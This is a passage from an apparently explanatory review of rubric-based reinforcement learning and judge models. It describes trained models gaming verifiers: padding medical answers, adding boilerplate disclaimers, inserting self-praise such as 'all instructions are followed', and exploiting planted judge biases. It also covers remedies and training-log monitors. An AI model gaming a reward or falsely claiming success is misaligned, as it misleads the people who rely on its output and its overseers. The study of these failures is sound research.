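The trained model covered more, but its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. One judge's ratings of overall quality also fell, though by less with a better verifier. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

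The reason may lie in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Most of these rewarded facts, and the rest rewarded disclaimers or features of style. *Absence-based* criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried only 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

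During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13 points to the rubric score and the second subtracted less than 0.2. The share rose most for criteria that call for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can satisfy many of these criteria by ending every answer with the same advice to see a doctor.

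The evidence linking this imbalance to the worse answers is only correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But they did not retrain the model with different weights, so they can't tell whether the weighting caused the longer answers or the lower ratings. They also ran each configuration only once.

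The same analysis found almost no correlation (−0.01) between satisfying presence-based criteria and the share of claims that were wrong. Answers that satisfied more of these criteria seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, though a patient who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements. The judges rated factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 1 to any answer with five or more false claims, however long it was, so the lower rating may largely reflect length.

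The judges' preference for the original model was measured directly, but their instructions made that result more likely. They were told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one, which is roughly how the two models differed. Judges without that instruction might have been more lenient.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the difference, because the model never trained on them and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria, but the smaller decline must come from the prompts or something else about the comparison.

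### Training and testing the verifier

Some models game a judge more crudely, by claiming success in their replies. Early in their experiments for *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model was adding statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier into giving high rewards.

The researchers' main remedy was a better verifier. They first trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to imitate human experts' verdicts and explanations, which raised its F1 score against human labels from 0.515 to 0.656. They then used reinforcement learning, with the share of verdicts that matched the experts' as the reward. This raised the score to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

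He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete. With the whole method, the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which Maverick's reply met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Maverick's score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%.

The evidence for the two extra criteria is weaker because it consists of sample replies. In one, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the extra criteria follows each joke with a note on the requirements it meets, then revises one joke and repeats the whole set several times. The model trained with them writes five jokes and stops. He and colleagues report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but don't say how often such replies occurred with or without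 them. The first criterion also targets a trick they had already seen, and it would not catch the medical model's long, fact-filled answers, which contain no self-praise.

The reward in these experiments was 1 if a reply met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward produced a score of 58.1% on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6% for partial credit, although the benchmark also counts only complete success, which favours this design. In the grandparents example, replies A and B would both score 0, so a model could no longer make up for a false claim by mentioning banks.

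If only replies that meet every criterion are rewarded, a model learns nothing from a prompt until one of its replies meets them all. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, prefer partial credit for long rubrics, since a reply that meets 28 of 30 criteria should earn more than one that meets 15. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose by 15.5 points, and its scores rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge.

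Mehta and colleagues try to prevent gaming before training begins. Whoever writes a criterion grades a reference reply by hand, checks that the verifier agrees, and then edits the reply so that the correct verdict changes. For "States that no single bank controls the record", the writer could delete that statement but leave "Everyone on the network shares one record." If the verifier still passes the edited reply, it is giving credit for something the reply doesn't state, and the writer rewrites the criterion. The reported gains come from the whole approach, so we can't tell from them how much this test contributes. The test also covers only the edits that the writer thinks of, while a model in training may try thousands of replies.

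### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the same verifier and rubric but varied which criteria counted. At each training step, the method drops a random fraction of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise a reply could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

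Dropping criteria at random is meant to make narrow tricks less dependable. Suppose one reply leads its group on a single criterion with a weight of 4, while another leads on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, the first reply loses its entire lead half the time, and the second only one time in 16. Their average leads are the same, but the reward for the narrow advantage is much noisier. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

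They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising and reached 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

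| Model size | Field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at 8B are less likely to be due to chance. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than dropping none, possibly because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer.

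Random dropping works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If two criteria both ask for a mention of banks, removing one still leaves the other to reward the same behaviour. With 50% dropout, both are dropped only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes criteria with similar wording together, and it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical model, compared with the weaker of its two ordinary dropout runs.

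### Stopping before the decline

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, ten points above its late-training average with half the criteria dropped. Stopping near the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout. But a developer who sees only the training judge's scores can't tell when the peak has passed, because those scores keep rising.

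Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no stronger judge. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and a program then measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without seeing it. The *self-internalization gap* is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token:

gap = log p(answer | request) − log p(answer | request, rubric).

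The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training, when the verifier's scores gave no reason to stop training.

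However, the panel's scores in that comparison also depend on the rubric. If the rubric rewards long answers full of facts, the answers the model writes with the rubric in view will probably be long too. The gap could then keep improving while the answers got worse for readers.

### Adding criteria during training

Neither dropout nor earlier stopping can penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. To catch such faults, rubrics can include negative criteria written in advance. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria about likely errors, but the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without them. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics was poor at predicting which errors the trained model would make.

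In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) address errors after they appear. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Under the original rubric, an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid earns the same full marks as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

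At each training step, the method takes eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each pair with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. A language model lists the meaningful differences, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the prompt's rubric before the reward is calculated. Compared with training on the original rubrics alone, the method improved results by up to 8%, including on public benchmarks.

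Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a benefit. If the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, the error in each training update is at most

*C* × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where *C* depends on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. It doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the argument assumes that the new criterion really belongs in the rubric and has the right weight.

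In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) question that assumption. Two answers from versions of the same model may differ in ways unrelated to quality, and a judge that sees only those answers has no example of an honest one. New criteria also pile up, and some may conflict. Their method therefore compares the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. The highest-scoring answer is the natural one to check because successful gaming is most likely to show up there.

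If the judge finds that the answer meets a criterion only by gaming it, the method either rewrites the criterion or adds a *resist* criterion that forbids the trick. Breaking any resist criterion reduces the whole reward to zero:

reward with veto = reward × (product of the verdicts on all resist criteria).

If "does not claim that a blockchain makes fraud impossible" became a resist criterion in the grandparents' rubric, reply B would score 0 and reply A would win. When the judge finds no gaming, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion. The difference can favour either answer, so the reference isn't an upper limit on quality.

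In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only this method's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers kept improving for all 300 training steps. This run was fairly short, since the medical score in the dropout experiments did not peak until around step 240, though the two set-ups differ too much to compare directly.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training begins and can be combined with remedies that act later. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics learns alongside the model being graded, within each training step. The criteria can then start out easy enough to distinguish between weak answers and become more demanding as the answers improve.

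Updating a rubric during training still depends on a judge that can recognise gaming. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B both to grade the answers and to look for tricks, so a trick that wins an undeserved grade may also go undetected. The model can compare an answer with a reference answer, but only for prompts where a good reference exists. The veto also makes a false rejection more harmful, because a clear and accurate explanation for the grandparents would receive no reward if the judge wrongly failed it on a single resist criterion.

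## What happens when a judge must apply a vague criterion?

A reply explaining blockchains either states that no single bank controls the record or it doesn't, even if a judge model gets this wrong. The criterion "is engaging" is vague because its wording leaves many cases open. Suppose one reply compares a blockchain to a village where everyone keeps a copy of the same gossip, and another explains it in calm, friendly sentences. A judge that passes the first and fails the second is applying a standard that didn't come from the rubric.

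Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. For example, "engaging" could mean funny, warm or hard to put down. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. If the rubric defines "engaging" as "holds the reader's attention", the term is no longer ambiguous, but the judge still has to decide how firmly a reply must hold attention. Criteria at the bottom of the rigidity scale often leave the judge to choose both the meaning and the boundary.

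*Ambiguity collapse* refers to a language model choosing one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion people would normally use to settle on a reading.

### One reading, applied everywhere

A person who grades "is engaging" also has to decide what the phrase means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this choice matters more when a language model makes it, partly because many people use the same few models. Users also tend to treat a model's verdict as the answer rather than as one opinion among several. A court has to give reasons for its interpretation of a disputed word, and the losing side can appeal, but there is usually no such procedure for a judge model's verdict.

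Training could make the effect of scale much stronger. If 60% of grandparents would prefer the friendly explanation and 40% the village gossip, a judge with one fixed reading might still prefer the friendly one every time. The model in training would then gradually stop writing the other, until almost all its replies were friendly explanations. The judge would appear perfectly consistent in every reliability check.

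Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't think agreement between judges solves the problem of vague criteria. They discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied rules from Anthropic's constitution, a set of principles for training its models. In 85% of the scenarios, the judges disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit. The researchers who ran the experiment saw this as inconsistency and proposed to reduce it, for example by making the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about humanity's benefit too. If all the judges had agreed, they would still have chosen one defensible reading over others, and the choice would have been harder to notice.

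This argument is conceptual, and it includes the concession that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. How much the choice matters depends on the criterion. A narrow reading of "engaging" matters little for a blockchain explanation, but the choice matters more for OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which requires a judge to recognise "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Political traditions disagree about what those terms mean.

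### Agreement between two judges

In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) compared two systems that answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had compiled from them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria. Cochran publicly registered the rubric and three predictions before scoring began, but none of the predictions concerned agreement between the judges.

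In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that both judges put the answers in the same order.

| Criterion | What it covers | Rank correlation | Gemini's average minus GPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting papers | Combines findings from at least two papers | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| Structure | Reads as one account, not as fragments | 0.65 | +1.12 |
| Conflict | Names contradictory findings | 0.41 | +1.50 |
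| Groundedness | Claims can be traced to the sources | 0.04 | +2.27 |

The choice of judge could change which system scored higher on groundedness. On one question, GPT-5.4 gave the retrieval system 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave them 4 and 10. Cochran had predicted that retrieval would do at least as well as the wiki on this criterion for three questions about single facts. Retrieval led by 0.67 points when the two judges' scores were averaged, but it would have trailed by 0.67 on Gemini's scores alone.

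Cochran observes that the judges agreed most on the most concrete criterion and least on the most holistic one, but warns that the study can't show that concreteness was the cause. It had only four criteria and didn't compare more and less concrete versions of any of them. Gemini also gave the wiki close to 10 on every criterion, which left few differences to rank. The two middle criteria fit the explanation less well, because the judges agreed less on "names contradictory findings" than on "reads as one account", even though the former sounds more concrete.

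Groundedness also differs from "is engaging" because whether a claim follows from a source is largely a factual matter. The unclear part is how to combine the support for a dozen or more claims into one number, for instance whether a single unsupported claim should lower the score by one point or five. The near-zero correlation is therefore evidence more about holistic ratings than about subjective qualities.

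A judge can still apply its own standard when it grades one claim at a time. Two people checked whether the cited evidence supported each of 100 claims from the answers, and they agreed on 94. GPT-5.4 agreed with one of them on 69 claims and with the other on 65, even after Cochran had corrected an error that hid part of the evidence from the model. In every remaining disagreement, the person rated the claim as supported, while GPT-5.4 rated it as partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. The two people seem to have agreed on how much support is enough, and the model required more.

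### A stable rating of engagingness

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, found that a judge's ratings of engagingness, a vague criterion, can be fairly stable. The main effect of vague wording may therefore not be to add noise.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues put outputs in the place of students and versions of the judging prompt in the place of questions. An output has a hidden quality θ. A prompt version has a sensitivity α and a threshold βₖ for each score *k*. The probability that the judge gives the output a score of at least *k* is

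P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

They ran seven judge models on each prompt in its original form, with typos, with extra line breaks and with a few synonyms. From the fitted model they calculated

reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates).

The usual minimum is 0.7. These are the ranges across the seven judges for replies in conversations:

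| Criterion | Points on the scale | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Engagingness | 3 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Naturalness | 3 | 0.57–0.87 |
| Groundedness | 2 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Understandability | 2 | 0.34–0.53 |

Engagingness was much more reliable than understandability, partly because it was scored on a three-point scale and understandability on a two-point scale, which carries less information. When Choi and colleagues moved engagingness to a five-point scale, its reliability rose to between 0.91 and 0.94, although its meaning was no clearer. The scale can't be the whole reason, since groundedness also had two points. Another possible reason is that nearly all the replies were understandable, which would leave little variation to measure.

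This coefficient measures how consistently one judge ranks outputs under almost identical prompts. A judge that took "engaging" to mean "long" would score very well on it. Choi and colleagues found that the judges' ratings of text correlated with human ratings at only about 0.2 to 0.5. A judge can therefore apply a vague criterion consistently, and the disagreement appears only when someone compares its verdicts with those of other judges or people. Much of the error would then be systematic, so training could exploit it.

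Choi and colleagues also measured how much a judge's use of the scale changed between prompt versions, and treated variation above 10% as a warning sign. GPT-4o's variation was 52% when it graded engagingness.

### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

Experienced researchers often have to say which of two ideas is better without being able to write down what "better" means. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether judge models can predict these choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

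The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores supported the same choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the choices, and the weakest matched about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of roughly ten points either way, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing, and only barely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

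The experts' 77% depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Before the discussions, researchers judging proposals for the same prompt agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement was 49% afterwards. Among post-discussion judgments made with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. It reached 83% when the scores also had to differ by at least two points, though that figure comes from only 19 comparisons. Experts seem to recognise some clearly better proposals and disagree about most of the rest.

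Recordings of the discussions show why they disagreed:

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
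| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the second row is clearly about what makes a proposal good. A sharper definition of quality would not have corrected a misreading or shown whether a technique will work. Low agreement on a vague criterion is therefore not always caused by its wording.

The models also made errors of their own. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Each proposal was written to answer a question, and the rubric said not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' justifications still relied on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although this test had only 18 pairs.

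A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels also record which proposals the researchers preferred, and those may not be the ones that would have succeeded.

Models look much better when there is a result to measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines experimental taste as efficiency, so a model that matches an expert's score with half the computing power has twice the taste. The model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had scored near chance on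 TASTE. But TASTE measures agreement with colleagues, while TasteVal measures results, so a model could do well on TasteVal and still be a poor substitute for an expert judge.

### Length, formatting and tone

When a criterion sets no standard, a judge may rely on features that are easy to see instead. Wang and colleagues list a preference for long answers, flattery, self-certification and particular surface forms among the known biases of judge models. Neat headings and a confident tone can make an explanation of blockchain look more thorough than a plain one with the same content. Judge models have also given high scores to outputs with no content.

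Length is the hardest of these to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. In Cochran's study, the wiki system averaged 740 words per answer and the retrieval system averaged 385. The wiki system also scored much higher on connecting papers. Its longer answers had more room for connections, but their length alone may also have impressed the judges, and the study can't separate the two effects.

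AlpacaEval added its correction for length in 2024. A regression estimates how the judge's choices depend on which model wrote the reply, on the instruction and on the difference in length. It then predicts how often the model would win if both replies were equally long. Here is a simplified case with invented numbers:

log-odds of winning = −0.2 (model) + 0.6 (extra length) = 0.4.

Log-odds of 0.4 correspond to winning 60% of comparisons. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2, or 45%, so the model wins most comparisons only because it writes more.

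The correction adjusts for only one feature, and it treats a useful extra paragraph the same as padding. It is also applied to a benchmark score after the judge has chosen, so if developers used the judge's raw choices as a reward, the model would still learn to write longer replies.

### Planting a bias in a judge

In ordinary training, several preferences act at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in which they know the bias because they added it. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with the reward

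reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus.

One judge model scores the reply against its rubric. A second looks for a single planted feature and sets the bonus to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. CHERRL records the score and the bonus separately, so the researchers can see which one is raising the reward.

They planted four biases, which favored particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular structure. For the grandparents' request, the blessing bias might reward "May you both be blessed with good health", and the self-praise bias "This is an excellent, crystal-clear explanation." They tested each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on medical conversations from HealthBench, for a total of eight training runs.

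The model learned to exploit the bias in six of them. Wang and colleagues marked the start of exploitation as the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds. The measures were the gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring replies that contained the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
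|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | | Never |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Structure | | Never |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It compares how common the feature was in successful replies, those with a rubric score above 0.5, and in unsuccessful ones. If 10% of successful replies and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be

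(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.17 / 0.83) ≈ 0.54.

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

On each dataset, the model found biases with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good replies reinforces all their features, including those that don't contribute to quality. A feature that often accompanies good replies would therefore spread even without a bonus, and the bonus speeds this up. Self-praise was more common in weak replies, so the rubric score worked against the bonus for it.

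However, none of the planted features was much more common in good replies (the highest odds ratio was 1.09), so the results show more directly that models are slow to find features typical of weak work. A model could find a judge's real preference for length faster than any bias in the table, because longer answers often satisfy more criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues saw in their medical model. With only six runs, the pattern could also have other causes. One may be how often a feature occurs, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two biases the model never exploited were too rare in its replies for the bonus to reinforce them.

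Once the model had found a bias, the feature usually spread quickly, becoming at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The structure bias on VerInstruct spread more slowly. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials with the words, 99% with the blessings, 95% with self-praise and only 66% with the structure. The share of replies using the structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus had a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The structure seems to have spread slowly because the model had difficulty writing it, not because the bonus was too small.

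### What the planted biases cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models without any bonus. The table gives IFBench scores for the models trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for those trained on HealthBench:

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Structure | 27.3 | |
| Blessings | | 43.2 |
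| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most on both benchmarks. All three biases left the model worse at following instructions than before training. In medicine, the models that learned to use the favoured words or blessings still improved slightly, but they missed most of the improvement that the same training produced without a bias.

A benchmark with its own judge model can miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares replies in pairs, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences that the model had learned to exploit. Among the medical models, the self-praising one scored lower, with 8.5 against 10.6 for the one trained without a bias.

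Training logs may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, replies, rubrics and total rewards from a run. It isn't told which bias was planted and doesn't see the bonus separately. It compares early replies with late ones to guess what has changed, then narrows down when the change began. Its best version came within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and missed by 82 in the sixth, where the structure bias had spread so gradually that the reference date was uncertain. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

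CHERRL shows how a model responds to a judge's existing preference. It can't show that vague wording causes the preference, because the researchers added the bonus to the score regardless of the rubric's wording. Vague criteria plausibly make the problem worse by leaving more verdicts to the judge's taste. Testing that would require training models with the same judge on a vague and a precise version of the same criterion.

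### Why keep a vague criterion at all?

Nobody can list every fault in advance. A reply could meet every precise criterion in the grandparents' rubric and still begin, "Don't worry, even people your age can follow this." If the rubric didn't include "is not condescending", the reply would get full marks. A judge asked for an overall rating might notice the insult and lower the score.

There is some evidence that overall judgments reveal such gaps. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the code that had passed its tests, and the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study preferred the original medical model when it could not see the rubric. In both cases, however, the overall judgment was not used in training. If it had been the reward, the model could have learned the judge's tastes too.

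Some qualities also have no definition that people would accept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that open wording often has a purpose. Diplomats leave clauses open so countries with different interests can sign the same treaty, and principles for training a model have to be general to cover situations nobody foresaw. Replacing "is engaging" with "contains a joke" would make graders agree more, but they would no longer be judging whether the output is engaging.

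This is a defence of open terms, but it supports judge models only to a limited extent. A word like "fair" stays open because people can argue over how to apply it, and a judge model that returns a bare pass or fail ends the argument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way to keep the question open in content moderation. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a post, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. A grader could do the same with "is engaging" and mark a reply as borderline when the verdicts differ. But this catches only cases where the verdict changes with the wording. If a judge always reads "engaging" as "friendly", every paraphrase may produce the same verdict, and the village gossip will fail each time without anyone reviewing the verdict.

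## Does making a criterion more specific improve grading?

The usual advice to anyone who writes a rubric is to replace vague words with statements that a grader can check. A rubric writer could apply it to "is clear for older readers", from the grandparents' rubric, in three steps:

| Step | Criterion | Approximate rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Is clear for older readers" | 2 |
| 1 | "Explains every technical term in everyday words" | 3 |
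| 2 | "Compares a blockchain to a paper account book" | 4 |
| 3 | "Contains the words 'account book'" | 5 |

Step 1 gives the judge something specific to look for. Two judges with different ideas of clarity would probably agree more often on whether a reply explains "hash" than on whether it is clear. But unexplained terms are only one source of confusion. A reply could pass step 1 and still confuse readers by describing how computers approve new entries before it mentions any record book.

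Step 2 makes the judge's work easier because it requires only one comparison. But the judge must then reject a reply that compares a blockchain to a village noticeboard, even though that could be just as clear, and accept one that mentions an account book and then continues in jargon.

At step 3, a program can do the checking. It would reject "a ledger like the one you kept in the shop" and accept "Unlike an account book, a blockchain is a distributed, cryptographically linked data structure."

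Reliability should therefore rise at every step, but validity might rise at first and then fall as the criterion moves away from what the user wanted.

### More detailed instructions for judges

An early test found that extra detail made surprisingly little difference. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave judge models three kinds of prompt and compared their scores with human ratings from eight datasets. The first prompt requested a rating of general quality. The second named a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third also defined the criterion and described each score from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for four of the judges:

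| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion improved grading by all four models. Adding the full description gave GPT-4 Turbo almost no further improvement, helped the smallest model and made Phi-3 worse. GPT-4 Turbo may already have graded "logicality" by much the same standard as the human raters.

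The descriptions were also longer but not much easier to check. For logicality, a story that "roughly makes sense" earned a 3, and one that "largely makes sense", with only one or two exceptions, earned a 4. A judge still had to decide whether a story made sense "roughly" or "largely".

More recent work on student essays suggests that detail can even reduce agreement. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open models score nearly 40,000 essays twice. One prompt gave only the scale and the names of any separate traits, such as "Cohesion". The other gave the full rubric text. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B:

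| Essay collection | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

With the full rubric, all five models did better on overall quality and worse on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, two did better, two did worse and one stayed the same. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. But the collections differ in their writers and rubrics as well as in the number of traits, so the comparison can't show that the number of traits caused the difference.

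The errors on ELLIPSE suggest another explanation, which is that the model and the human raters may have applied different standards. People learning English wrote these essays, and Llama 3.1 70B scored their grammar about one point below the human raters on a five-point scale, whether the prompt gave the trait name or the full rubric. For cohesion, the model was 0.12 points too harsh with the trait name and 0.55 points too harsh with the full rubric. Neither prompt mentioned that the writers were learners. The rubric reserves the top score for "flexible and effective use" of syntax, which a human rater may judge by what a very good learner can do and the model may judge by what a fluent adult can do.

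*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation, using some of the same essays. Judge models came closest to human raters when a score's description pointed to something visible in the text, and did worse when the description's meaning seemed to depend on the group being graded or on the raters' habits. The study could not rule out other causes, such as a tendency to avoid top scores. If unwritten conventions are the main problem, adding a sentence about who wrote the essays might help more than further definitions.

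A consistent error is also fairly easy to find. On ELLIPSE, five essays with human scores were usually enough to show that a model was too harsh or too lenient. A developer could then add the missing points back, although this would not correct the model's ranking of the essays.

### Rewriting the criteria that divide judges

Before making a rubric more specific, its writer has to decide which criteria need attention. Disagreement among judges looks like a useful clue, and it requires no human labels. In October 2026, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a procedure based on it:

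1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate requirements, unless the rubric already lists them.
2. Five judge models mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable on a sample of outputs.
3. A program ranks the requirements by how often pairs of judges give different verdicts.
4. The editor rewrites the most disputed requirements, up to five per list and never more than half of it.

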